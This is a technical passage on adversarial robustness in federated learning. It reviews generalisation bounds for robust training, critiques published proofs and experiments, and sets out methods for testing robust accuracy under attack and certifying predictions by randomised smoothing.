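Tu and colleagues cover separate perturbations by bounding the risk over a Wasserstein ball that contains the distribution of adversarial examples for every model. Because the worst distribution in the ball depends on w, they use the same kind of duality as WAFL, here with the 1-Wasserstein distance. This replaces the maximum over distributions with an average, over examples, of the worst penalised loss around each one, where the penalty is γ times the distance the example moves. For fixed w and γ, the worst penalised loss is an ordinary function of the example, so the standard tools for uniform convergence apply. Tu and colleagues measure the size of the class of these functions by covering numbers, which count how many functions are needed to approximate every function in the class.

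The proof assumes that the examples and the loss are bounded, and that moving away from any example raises the loss at most in proportion to the distance moved. When ε is zero, the result reduces to an ordinary risk bound, whereas an earlier bound by Lee and Raginsky grew without limit as ε approached zero.

This approach has two drawbacks for a federated trainer. The 1-Wasserstein ball allows changes that are much more harmful than those allowed by a limit on each input, so the bound may be far above the worst-case risk. The theorem also assumes that all examples come from one distribution, so with non-IID data the trainer would have to apply it to each client separately. If the bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples, splitting 50,000 examples equally among ten clients makes each client's bound about three times as large as the bound for the full dataset.

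It is unclear how much extra data robustness requires in general. According to Tu and colleagues, Schmidt and colleagues found that learning one specific distribution against an ℓ∞ adversary takes on the order of √d times as many examples, where d is now the number of input coordinates. For CIFAR-10 images, √d is about 55. But Cullina and colleagues showed that an adversary does not increase the VC dimension of linear classifiers, so a uniform bound for those models need not get worse.

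### Averaging by similarity

FedWAvg, which gives more weight to clients whose final layer points in nearly the same direction as the shared model's, has its own uniform-convergence bound. Let cₖ be the cosine of the angle between client k's final layer and the shared one. The server gives client k a weight proportional to exp(qcₖ), where the trainer chooses the scale q. With q = 10, a client with a cosine of 0.9 gets 37% of the weight of a client with a cosine of 1. With q = 1 it gets 90%, and with q = 0 all clients get equal weight.

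Let 𝒞 be the uniform-convergence term for equal weights, B the largest possible loss, and Δ the difference between the largest and smallest cosines. *Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers* proves that, if a suitable uniform-convergence bound exists,

$$R(w)\;\le\;\hat R_q(w)+e^{2q}\,\mathcal{C}+\min\{2,q\Delta\}\,B$$

where R̂_q(w) is the robust training risk with clients weighted as in FedWAvg. For q = 10, the factor e²𐞥 is about 485 million. This is much larger than necessary when the clients' final layers are similar. No client's weight can exceed e^(qΔ)/m, and the same argument then gives a factor of e^(qΔ/2). With q = 10 and Δ = 0.01, that is only 1.05, and the last term is 0.1B.

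A trainer can avoid both drawbacks. A uniform-convergence bound holds for every model in the class, regardless of how the server averaged the clients, so the trainer can measure the FedWAvg model's training risk with equal weights and add 𝒞 unchanged. The theorem gives no reason to expect FedWAvg to generalise better, and the paper does not claim that it does.

The case for FedWAvg is therefore experimental. The experiments used 12 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 with five clients, using seven PGD steps on half of the inputs and a radius of 8/255. The table shows their average robust accuracy under PGD.

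| Classes on each client | FedAvg | FedWAvg, q = 10 | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 22.8% | 23.3% | 3 of 12 |
| Two | 8.0% | 11.3% | 10 of 12 |

FedWAvg helped when the clients' data differed most, but sometimes lowered clean accuracy. For one of the larger models, trained on clients with two classes each, robust accuracy rose from 4.96% to 13.79% while clean accuracy fell from 87.81% to 83.62%. The weights became nearly equal after about ten rounds, so the method differs from FedAvg mainly at the start of training.

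### What happens when one example changes

Ding and colleagues study the training algorithm instead of the model class. Training on the clients' data gives weights w. Replacing one example on one client with a fresh example z′ from the same client's distribution, then training again, gives w′. The algorithm is on-average stable with constant β if the expected difference between the two models' worst-case losses on z′ is at most β, whichever example was replaced.

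The second model trained on z′ and the first did not, so the difference in their losses on z′ measures how much training on an example lowers its loss. The average of this difference over all examples and random draws is the expected generalisation gap, which is therefore at most β.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, the average of the means of ten clients that each hold 100 numbers. Replacing one number changes w by a thousandth of the difference between the old and new numbers. If the loss on z is (w − z)² and each client's numbers have variance 1, the expected gap is 0.002, however much the clients' means differ. If an adversary can move z by 0.5, the loss becomes (|w − z| + 0.5)². When all the numbers come from the same normal distribution, the gap then rises to 0.0028, but it still halves when the amount of data doubles.

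*Understanding Generalization of Federated Learning via Stability* (2023) derived generalization bounds for ordinary federated learning with FedAvg, FedProx and Scaffold. Adversarial training is harder to analyse because the worst-case loss is not smooth.

### Why the worst-case loss is not smooth

A stability proof compares two training runs whose data differ in one example. In most steps, both runs use the same example. If the gradient changes gradually with the weights, nearly identical models receive nearly identical updates and stay close together.

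The gradient of the worst-case loss can jump, because the worst perturbation can jump. Take a linear model with one weight w, the input 0.4 with label +1, and ε = 0.1. If w is slightly positive, the adversary lowers the input to 0.3 and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is about −0.15. If w is slightly negative, the adversary raises the input to 0.5 and the gradient is about −0.25. Suppose two training runs have reached w = 0.0001 and w = −0.0001. After one step on this same example with a learning rate of 1, their weights are about 0.15 and 0.25. The size of this jump depends on ε, and more training data do not reduce it.

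Ding and colleagues analyse three ways of dealing with these jumps.

**Surrogate smoothing** replaces the worst-case loss with the largest loss within distance ε of the example. The two are essentially the same, so the clients train as usual. The analysis allows the gradient to jump by up to 2εL_x, where L_x bounds how fast the gradient with respect to the weights changes as the input moves.

Randomised smoothing averages the worst-case loss over small random shifts to the weights. In one dimension, averaging |w| over shifts of up to ν in either direction replaces the corner at zero with the curve (w² + ν²)/(2ν), whose slope changes gradually. A client estimates the average gradient from Q random shifts and must recompute its adversarial inputs for each one. With ten PGD steps and Q = 5, an update takes about 55 times the computation of ordinary training, compared with 11 times for PGD training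 alone.

**Over-parameterised smoothing** relies on a wide network with one hidden layer and smooth activations, which excludes ReLU. Ding and colleagues treat the worst-case loss of such a network as smooth, but its gradient can jump at any width. Suppose half of the h hidden units have incoming weight a and outgoing weight 1/√h, and the other half have −a and −1/√h. If the activation is tanh, which meets their conditions, the output for an input x is √h tanh(ax). For x = 0.4 and label 1, the worst input is 0.4 − ε when a is positive and 0.4 + ε when a is negative, so the gradient jumps at a = 0. The loss seems to be smooth only if the perturbation stays fixed as the weights change.

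### Measuring how much the clients differ

The bounds also depend on how different the clients are. Ding and colleagues measure this by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For client i, let Dᵢ be the largest of three distances:

- between the client's clean data and its adversarial examples;
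- between the client's clean data and all clients' clean data;
- between all clients' clean data and all their adversarial examples.

If L is the largest possible length of the loss gradient with respect to the weights, their lemma states that

$$\|\nabla R_i(w)-\nabla R(w)\|\;\le\;(2\varepsilon L_x+6L)\,D_i$$

This upper limit is often weak. Two gradients of length at most L differ by at most 2L, so the lemma gives no tighter limit once Dᵢ reaches 1/3.

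For images, Dᵢ is likely to be close to 1. Image files store brightness in whole steps, but PGD can change a pixel by a fraction of a step, which produces an image that cannot occur in the clean data. The distance between clean and adversarial data can therefore be 1 even when the radius is tiny and all clients have the same distribution.

This also weakens the paper's untested proposal to weight each client by the distance between its clean and adversarial data. On images, the weights would be nearly equal. Where the distances did differ, the formula would give more weight to the clients whose data the attack changed most, whereas slack usually gives such clients less weight.

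### The bounds for plain and slack training

Each bound is the sum of the terms in one row of the table, with constants omitted. T is the number of rounds, N is the number of examples on the smallest client, D is the largest of the Dᵢ, and Δ₀ is the initial risk minus the lowest possible risk. For plain training, r is 1.

| Smoothing | Error from jumps or sampling | Effect of the initial risk | Effect of differences between clients |
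|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | εT log T | T√(Δ₀ log T) / (rmN) | T log T (ε + 1)D / (rmN) |
| Randomised | T^(1/4) log T / √Q | T^(3/4)√Δ₀ / (rmN) | T((ε + 1)D)^(1/3) / (rmN) |
| Over-parameterised | None | √(TΔ₀) / (rmN) | T(ε²√h + 1)D / (rmN) |

The first term for surrogate smoothing comes from the jumps, which can repeatedly push the two runs apart. For randomised smoothing, it comes from estimating an average gradient with only Q samples. The second term is larger when training starts far from the lowest risk, because gradients are then larger and one example can move the model further. The third term grows with the differences between clients for the same reason. The second and third terms shrink when clients have more data, because each example then has less influence.

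As a numerical example, take 100 rounds, ε = 8/255, and ten clients with 5,000 examples each. Let Δ₀ be 2.3, the loss from random guessing among ten classes, and let D be 1.

| Smoothing | First term | Second term | Third term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 14.4 | 0.0065 | 0.0095 |
| Randomised, Q = 5 | 6.5 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 |
| Over-parameterised, h = 10,000 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0022 |

For surrogate smoothing, the first term is six times the loss from random guessing, and more data does not reduce it. In the single-weight example, by contrast, the true gap shrank in proportion to the amount of data. For randomised smoothing, reducing the first term to 0.1 would take about 21,000 random shifts per update. The over-parameterised bound looks small, but it leaves out unknown constants and depends on the doubtful claim of smoothness.

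Ding and colleagues compare how fast the bounds grow with T, and they rank randomised smoothing best and over-parameterised smoothing worst, the reverse of the order in these numbers. The third theorem requires the width h to grow at least as fast as T², so its last term also grows as T². If h equals T² in the example, the over-parameterised bound exceeds the randomised one only after roughly 60,000 rounds. Such bounds can help identify which quantities affect the gap, but they do not bound the error of a real model.

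### What the slack bound covers

Slack training gives more weight to the clients with the lowest adversarial loss. If it favours k of the m clients with slack parameter α, the table's r becomes

$$r=1+\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{2k}{m}$$

With α = 1/6 and one favoured client out of five, r is 1.08. The terms that depend on the data fall by about 7%, and the first term stays the same. In the surrogate example, the same reduction would lower the total only from 14.464 to 14.462.

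The proof does not justify even this improvement. Ding and colleagues derive two upper bounds, one for replacing an example on a favoured client and one for replacing an example on any other client. They then double the second bound and subtract the first. Subtracting upper bounds is not valid. For example, a number that is below both 3 and 2 need not be below 2 × 2 − 3 = 1.

The factor of 1.08 is correct for the other clients, whose weight falls from 20% to 18.5%. But the favoured client's weight rises to 25.9%, so its examples have about 1.3 times as much influence as under equal weights. If the same client is favoured in every round, the average influence of an example, weighted as in the slack risk, rises by about 2%. Equal weights minimize this average, so this argument gives no reason to expect slack to reduce the gap.

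The bound also limits the gap in the slack-weighted average, where high-loss clients count for less, rather than in the ordinary average. Suppose there are ten clients, α = 0.5, and the five with the lowest losses get more weight. Each of these five has a weight of 15%, and each of the others has 5%. If the gap is 0.1 for the five low-loss clients and 0.5 for the rest, the slack-weighted gap is 0.2 but the ordinary average is 0.3. A trainer who wants a guarantee for the average client therefore cannot use the slack bound directly, and the bound is even less useful as a guarantee for the worst client.

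### The experiments on SVHN

Ding and colleagues tested the predicted trends on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. They measured the gap as robust accuracy on the training data minus robust accuracy on the test data. The gap grew with the attack radius and with the differences between clients, and it shrank as the number of clients rose. Randomised smoothing had the smallest gap, and slack reduced the gap for suitable values of α. Increasing Q also reduced it, though they recommend keeping Q at 5 or below to limit computation.

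The radius results show only the direction of the effect, because the paper gives radii such as 1.0 and 2.0 without a unit. The effect of the number of clients is also hard to interpret. SVHN has a fixed number of images, so dividing it among twice as many clients halves N and leaves mN unchanged. The formula for dividing the data also makes the clients more alike as their number grows. At the setting used for this test, 81% of a client's data comes from its assigned classes with 20 clients, and 61% with 40. The smaller gap may therefore come from the clients being more similar.

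The comparison of smoothing methods has a similar problem because the over-parameterised version used a smaller network than the other two. All runs also kept the learning rate at 0.01, whereas the theorems for surrogate and randomised smoothing require a rate that falls during training. For randomised smoothing, the permitted rate is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights, which is about 3,300 for a network with 11 million weights.

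A model with a smaller gap can still be less robust on new data. For example, a model with 80% robust accuracy in training and 50% on test data has a gap of 30 points, while a model with 45% and 43% has a gap of only two points but a lower test accuracy. Noise in the weights could reduce the gap just by making the training data harder to fit, so a trainer should compare robust test accuracies as well as gaps.

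### Robust overfitting and when to stop

In robust overfitting, a model keeps improving on its adversarial training examples while its robustness on new inputs gets worse. *Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers* lists it among the difficulties of adversarial training. The late drops in robust accuracy that Zhu and colleagues measured in federated training fit this description, although client drift may have caused part of them.

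The stability bounds grow with the number of rounds, which is consistent with stopping early. But they would grow in the same way if longer training did no harm, so a trainer can't use them to decide when to stop. A trainer can use held-out data instead. After each round, every client can attack the shared model on inputs it has kept out of training and report the error rate. The server then keeps the model from the round with the lowest error.

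Held-out data also give a much tighter bound than any of the theorems above. If a finished model is tested on 10,000 fresh inputs under a stated attack, then with 95% probability its true error rate under that attack is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured rate. If the trainer uses the same inputs to choose the best of 50 rounds, the margin rises to 1.9 points, because the chosen model may have scored best partly by chance. Using a separate test set avoids this increase.

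The FedWAvg paper reports the best robust accuracy in each 50-round run, which hides any decline after the best round. This also makes small differences unconvincing, such as the average gain of half a point when each client had four classes.

### What the bounds assume about unseen clients

New data can mean new inputs from the same clients or inputs from a client that was not in training. The bounds of Ding and colleagues cover only the first case, because the risk they bound is an average over the distributions of the m training clients. The FedWAvg bound has the same limit. Sun and Wei's bound can cover a new client if its distribution is a mixture of the training clients' distributions and the adversary chooses the mixture.

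Tu and colleagues' approach can also cover a client outside the training data, but the trainer must choose a larger Wasserstein ball. If a new camera shifts every image by 0.05 and an adversary can then shift each one by another 0.1, the ball needs a radius of 0.15. With a radius of 0.1, the bound would cover either shift alone but not both together.

None of these four analyses treats the clients as a sample from a larger population. The factor mN in the stability bounds is the same for ten clients with 5,000 examples each as for 1,000 clients with 50 examples each. But a trainer can learn much less from ten hospitals than from 1,000 about how the next hospital's data may differ. To find out how robust the model will be on new clients, the trainer has to test it on clients whose data was not used in training.

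## Measuring robust accuracy by attack

A tester has to attack a finished model to find out how robust it is, because random noise rarely produces the inputs that make it fail. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an adversary who searches for it may find it. Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, so the tester should try to lower the measured accuracy as far as possible.

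### A test procedure

The test needs inputs that nobody used to train the model or to choose the best round. If the attacker can move each input anywhere within a ball around it, the test can go as follows.

1. State the norm, the radius in the original units and what the attacker knows.
2. Measure clean accuracy. Count every input that the model already gets wrong as an error under attack too, since the attacker may leave it unchanged.
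3. Attack the other inputs with PGD, using for example 100 steps and ten random restarts. Keep increasing both numbers until accuracy stops falling.
4. Run AutoAttack on the inputs that survive.
5. If the defence has an unusual component, such as added noise, design an attack that takes it into account and run it on the survivors.
6. Check for gradient masking.
7. Report the share of all inputs that survived every attack, next to clean accuracy.

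Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 test inputs correctly. PGD fools it on 250 of these, AutoAttack on another 30, and a tailored attack on another 20. Its clean accuracy is 80% and its robust accuracy is 50%. Running each attack only on the inputs that the earlier attacks failed on saves time and gives the same count as running every attack on every input.

A claim of robustness that sets no limit on the attacker is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute with a large enough change to the input. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask testers to stay within the limits stated for the defence. They also advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defence may keep some information secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each prediction, but only if the secret is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it.

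### How much a stronger attack changes the result

When Zizzo and colleagues retested their FE-MNIST models with 100 PGD steps and 40 random restarts, robust accuracy dropped by 10 to 20%. They don't make clear whether this is in percentage points. If it is, their best federated model fell from 33.69% to between 14% and 24%. If the drop is relative, the model fell to between 27% and 30%. Either way, the drop is at least about as large as the 3.5-point difference between central and federated training. The centrally trained model's accuracy also dropped, and Zizzo and colleagues had not found the cause.

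The retest took up to 4,000 gradient computations per input, 100 times as many as a single search of 40 steps. A tester attacks each input only once, after training, so it can use a much stronger search than the clients can.

A weak attack overestimates robust accuracy by an amount that depends on the model, so a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number. Tang and colleagues tested several federated methods on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD and with AutoAttack. For end-to-end adversarial training, accuracy was 1.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. For FedDF-AT, which combines clients' models by training a shared model to imitate them, it was 6.2 points lower, falling from 24.88% to 18.72%. On Caltech-256, FedRBN had 3.14% accuracy under PGD and 0% under AutoAttack.

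Changing the attack can also reverse a close ranking. In the same tests, FedDrop-AT and FedRolex-AT, which both train parts of a large network on each client, had robust accuracy of 54.21% and 54.13% under PGD, but 53.23% and 53.51% under AutoAttack. These differences are too small to justify preferring either method.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a model look robust because the model's gradients do not lead the attack to harmful inputs, even though those inputs still exist and a better attack can find them. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) explains that a defence can mask gradients, intentionally or not, by removing them, making them too small or adding noise to them.

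For example, multiplying the weights of the linear classifier (2, −1) by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged, so the model is exactly as robust as before. But for the input (0.4, 0.2) with label +1, the score is now 600, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to e⁻⁶⁰⁰. This rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so PGD that starts at the input never moves. The prediction looks safe at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25, although the model still misclassifies (0.15, 0.45), which is within that radius.

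Random restarts help. The gradient is large enough to use only where the score is below about 100, which is true of about one random starting point in 16, so 40 restarts give a 92% chance that at least one search succeeds. A tester who suspects the cause can divide the score by 1,000 before computing the gradient, and PGD then works from any starting point. Zizzo and colleagues used this kind of rescaling to expose a model that malicious clients had made to look robust.

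*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, lists four signs of gradient masking:

- A single-step attack fools the model more often than a multi-step attack, which can search more of the neighbourhood.
- A black-box attack, which doesn't use the model's weights, does better than a white-box attack, which does.
- The attack doesn't fool the model on every input even when there is no limit on the perturbation.
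- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds another sign of gradient masking, a large gap between a reasonable single-step attack and other attacks. Such a gap suggests that the gradient at the input poorly predicts the loss nearby. Black-box attacks are useful for comparison because they don't rely on gradients, so masking doesn't affect them.

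*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) gives an example of a model that passes such checks. As the perturbation radius grew, the model's accuracy under white-box attack fell to zero, and its loss under a single-step attack rose linearly. Black-box attacks reduced its accuracy less than strong gradient attacks did.

The federated results of Zhang and colleagues pass one of these checks. On three larger datasets and with five kinds of adversarial training, the black-box Square attack always reduced accuracy less than 20 steps of PGD did. On CIFAR-100, for example, DBFAT had 31.57% accuracy under Square and 24.47% under PGD.

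Results from Dang and colleagues suggest problems with the attack evaluation. With ten clients and IID data, their CIFAR-10 model had 66.23% clean accuracy but 77% accuracy under PGD and 76% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The single-step attack was much more effective than PGD, lowering accuracy to 51.51%. If all the tests used the same inputs, the worst-case accuracy is at most 51.51%, and the PGD figure is weak evidence of robustness.

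A likely cause is that their procedure adds random noise to the attacked images before the model classifies them. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, over three times the attack radius of 0.031, so it can drown out a chosen perturbation. An attacker who knows about the noise can average the gradient over many random draws to look for a perturbation that still works with the noise added. Until someone runs such an attack, it is unclear how much protection the noise gives.

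A model can pass every check on the list and still have masked gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes the problem as still evolving, with no single procedure covering every kind of model and defence.

### What AutoAttack adds

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, introduced AutoAttack to make tests less dependent on the tester's choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which still calls it a popular benchmark, lists the four in the main version:

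- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size;
- targeted Auto-PGD, which pushes the input towards particular wrong classes and uses a different loss, the difference of logits ratio;
- targeted FAB, which looks for the smallest change that carries the input across a decision boundary;
- Square, which makes random changes in square patches, keeps those that help and needs no gradients.

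The second loss avoids the scaling problem. In its basic form, it subtracts the highest other score from the correct class's score, divides the result by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and reverses the sign. For scores of 5, 3 and 1 with the first class correct, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.5 and doesn't shrink its gradient. With the same multiplication, the cross-entropy loss and its gradient round to zero.

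AutoAttack's fixed settings make results easier to compare, but the attack can't adapt to a new defence. Carlini and colleagues warn that people have tuned existing attacks only against existing defences, so the default settings may work badly on a new one. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes a study in which properly adapted attacks could break each of thirteen published defences.

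This is why RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, gives two figures for each model. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that these are the model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known robust accuracy, meaning the lowest anyone has found. AutoAttack also can't test every neighbourhood set. If the claim concerns one affine transformation per client, the tester has to search for the transformation that most worsens the model's performance on all of that client's inputs together.

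### Counting an input as safe only if every attack fails

Suppose one attack fools a model on images 1 to 4 of ten, and another fools it on images 4 to 7. Accuracy is 60% under each attack, so the average is also 60%. But an attacker can choose the better attack for each image, and the model classifies only three images correctly under both. The robust accuracy is therefore at most 30%.

Averaging the accuracies also rewards weak tests, because adding a useless attack raises the average without changing how many inputs survive every attack. To count those inputs, the tester has to record each attack's result on each input, since the separate accuracies can't be used to work out whether two attacks fooled the model on the same inputs.

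Zhang and colleagues summarise some of their results as an average over four attacks: a single-step attack, PGD, PGD with momentum and Carlini–Wagner. They also report results for each attack separately, which lets readers compare the average with the result under AutoAttack, which runs several attacks and counts an input as safe only if all of them fail. The table makes this comparison for CIFAR-10 with IID clients. AVMixup trains on blends of clean and perturbed inputs.

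| Training | Average over four attacks | Lowest of the four | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 28.11% | 26.11% | 22.09% |
| TRADES | 26.50% | 23.07% | 20.89% |
| AVMixup | 26.54% | 24.07% | 22.25% |
| DBFAT | 29.60% | 28.57% | 24.25% |

The average is four to six points too high in every row. It also puts PGD training 1.6 points ahead of AVMixup, but that lead disappears under AutoAttack. On MNIST, PGD training averages 61.48% but scores 50.43% under AutoAttack.

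AutoAttack isn't always the strongest attack. On Fashion-MNIST with non-IID clients, the TRADES model had 39.61% accuracy under AutoAttack but 31.80% under Carlini–Wagner. If both attacks used the same radius and inputs, the model is robust on at most 31.80% of those inputs. A tester who runs attacks besides AutoAttack should therefore count an input as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

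The gap between average and worst case can be much larger when the attacks cover different neighbourhood sets. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Accuracy against the worst combination was below random guessing, even though average results had improved. Very strong settings can make such a test too harsh for some applications, so the tester should include only attacks the claim is meant to cover.

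### Attacks made on another client's model

Every FedAvg client receives the shared weights, so a white-box test is the realistic one. Some federated methods give each client its own version of the model, so an attacking client knows a similar model but not the victim's. How much this protects the victim depends on transfer, meaning how often adversarial examples made on one model also fool another.

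Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, measured how well adversarial examples transfer among 40 clients with non-IID data. They made examples on each client's model with ten steps of PGD within an ℓ₂ radius of 4.5, and tested them on all the other clients' models. For comparison, they made examples on a separately trained model, to imitate an attacker outside the federation. None of these models was adversarially trained. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results.

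| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, attack from another client | Accuracy, attack from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, one shared model | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| FedEM, personalised models | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| Each client trains alone | 38% | 33% | 38% |

Clients that trained alone resisted one another's attacks best, but their models were too inaccurate to be useful. FedEM, which gives each client its own mixture of several shared models, fell between training alone and FedAvg's single shared model. On a dataset of news articles, the FedAvg model had 25% accuracy against an outside attacker and 0% against another client. So a test that uses only outside attacks can make a shared model look much safer than it is.

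Kim and colleagues, however, measured clean accuracy on the victim's data and accuracy under attack on altered versions of the attacker's data. When clients hold different classes, a victim's model may get some of the attacker's inputs wrong even when they are unaltered. The difference between the columns is therefore only a rough measure of the damage the attack does.

Attacks transferred less between clients when their models were less alike. Kim and colleagues measured the distance between two models' decision boundaries along the direction of an attack. The average distance was 0 for FedAvg, 4.5 for FedEM and 24 for clients that trained alone. They also found that adversarial training alone gave only limited protection against attacks from other clients. Combining it with personalised models increased robustness to these attacks by at least 60% in relative terms.

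*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* found a similar pattern in 2026, with 10 or 100 clients. Attacks succeeded less often as the distance between the attacker's and the victim's weights grew. The difference in loss between the two models also tended to grow with the difference in their class shares. The rank correlations were above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

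The paper derives an upper bound on this difference in loss that is meant to grow with the difference in class shares. As printed, the bound sums signed differences, which always cancel to zero, whereas the experiments use absolute differences. Even a corrected bound could not show that a client with unusual data is safe, because the true difference in loss may be far below it.

Without adversarial training, accuracy on transferred examples was below 1% in every test, for both IID and non-IID data. With adversarial training, accuracy depended heavily on whether the clients' data was IID. For the smaller of two networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy under four transferred attacks was between 78% and 84% on IID data and between 45% and 49% on non-IID data. Clean accuracy fell much less, from 93.53% to 86.14%.

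These figures are not comparable with white-box results, where the attacker has the model's weights. The 59% accuracy that Tang and colleagues' best model reached on CIFAR-10 was measured under a white-box attack, so it can't be ranked against an accuracy of 84% here, even at the same radius. A personalised model needs both a white-box attack on each client's own model, to measure its worst-case robustness, and a test with transferred examples, to measure how much protection the differences between clients add.

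### Results for single clients

The tester should also measure robust accuracy for each client separately. Zizzo and colleagues found that clients with higher clean accuracy also tended to have higher robust accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' test on photographs of faces, FedEM's mean accuracy against other clients was 13%, with a standard deviation of 20 points across clients. Accuracy can't be negative, so some clients must have done far better than the average, while many were probably close to zero.

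But small test sets also produce a spread. If a model's robust accuracy is p and the test has n independent inputs, the 95% interval is approximately

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a robust accuracy of 36%, the 95% confidence interval is ±0.9 percentage points with 10,000 test images and ±9 points with 100. Zizzo and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 test set equally among 51 clients, which leaves each client with about 196 images and an interval of ±6.7 points. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take about 2,200 images per client.

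The lowest result is especially unreliable because the tester picks it after seeing all the results. Suppose 100 clients each have 100 test images and the true robust accuracy is 36% for every client. The lowest measured accuracy will still be about 24% on average, and the highest about 48%. The tester needs intervals of about ±17 points to cover all 100 clients at once with 95% confidence, instead of the ±9 needed for a single client.

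One remedy is to split each client's test data in half, pick the worst client using one half, and measure its accuracy on the other. The selection doesn't bias this measurement, but with 50 images its interval is ±13 points. Another remedy is to estimate how much of the spread between clients is real. If the clients' results have a standard deviation of 8 points and chance accounts for 4.8, the true standard deviation is about √(8² − 4.8²) = 6.4 points.

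These intervals do not account for the error from using a weak attack. A stronger attack could lower every client's accuracy by more than the interval's width, and could lower some clients' accuracy more than others'. All clients should therefore run the same attack with the same number of steps and restarts, even if some have slow devices.

### What a report must contain

Readers can compare robust accuracies from different reports only if each report gives:

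- the neighbourhood set, norm and radius, with the scale of the inputs;
- what the attacker knows, and whether the attack used the shared model, the client's own model or another client's;
- the loss, step size, number of steps and number of restarts for each attack, and the version of AutoAttack;
- any noise or other processing at test time, and how the attack allowed for it;
- clean accuracy on the same inputs;
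- accuracy under each attack, and the share of inputs that survived all of them;
- the results of the checks for gradient masking;
- the network, the number of clients and how the data were divided among them;
- the number of test inputs, the interval, and whether the average gives equal weight to clients or to inputs;
- the number of test inputs per client, the spread between clients, and the worst client's accuracy with an interval that allows for its selection;
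- whether the model comes from the last round or the best one, and which data the trainer used to choose it.

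## Certifying individual predictions

Proving that a finished model's worst-case risk is below some level requires certificates, because no attack can prove it. Two common ways to obtain them are randomised smoothing and interval bounds. Both use only the final weights, so a certificate is valid regardless of how the model was trained, even if client drift or non-IID data made it harder to obtain. Gradient masking has no effect on either method, because neither searches with gradients.

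### Randomised smoothing, step by step

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replace a model's prediction with a vote. The original model classifies noisy copies of the input, and the smoothed model predicts the class that is most likely under the noise. Their procedure for certifying one prediction is:

1. Make 100 copies of the input and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Note the class that the model predicts most often.
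2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the model predicts that class.
3. From this count, compute a lower limit p on the probability of the class. The limit may be too high with a probability of at most α = 0.001.
4. If p is 1/2 or less, abstain. Otherwise, certify that the smoothed prediction stays the same for every change of ℓ₂ length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32. The second step uses new copies because the winner of the first vote may have won partly by luck.

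The formula is based on the model that is easiest to fool for a given p. Cohen and colleagues show that this is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, this classifier's probability for the class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, it falls from 0.9 to 0.69 at a distance of 0.2 and to 0.5 at 0.32. Any other model with the same p has at least as high a probability at the same distance.

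For linear models the radius is exact. The classifier with weights (2, −1) gives the input (0.4, 0.2) a score of 0.6, and noise with σ = 0.25 gives the score a standard deviation of 0.559. The correct class then has a probability of Φ(0.6/0.559) = 0.858, which gives a radius of 0.268, equal to the input's ℓ₂ distance from the decision boundary.

The theorem holds for any original model, but its guarantee covers only the smoothed model's vote, so a trainer who certifies the smoothed model and then deploys the original one has no guarantee.

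### The ℓ∞ radius is much smaller

An ℓ₂ ball of radius R contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius R/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ₂ radius of 0.32 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 1.5/255. The usual attacks on CIFAR-10 use an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and a guarantee covering them would require an ℓ₂ radius of 1.74.

Noise with σ = 0.25 can't reach that radius with 100,000 copies, because even if every copy gets the same class, the lower limit p is 0.99993 and the radius is 0.95. To reach it, p would have to be at least 0.99975 with σ = 0.5 or 0.959 with σ = 1, but noise as strong as σ = 1 hides most of what is in a small image. Higher resolution doesn't help much. An image with twice as many pixels in each direction tolerates about twice as much noise, because neighbouring pixels average it out, but √d also doubles.

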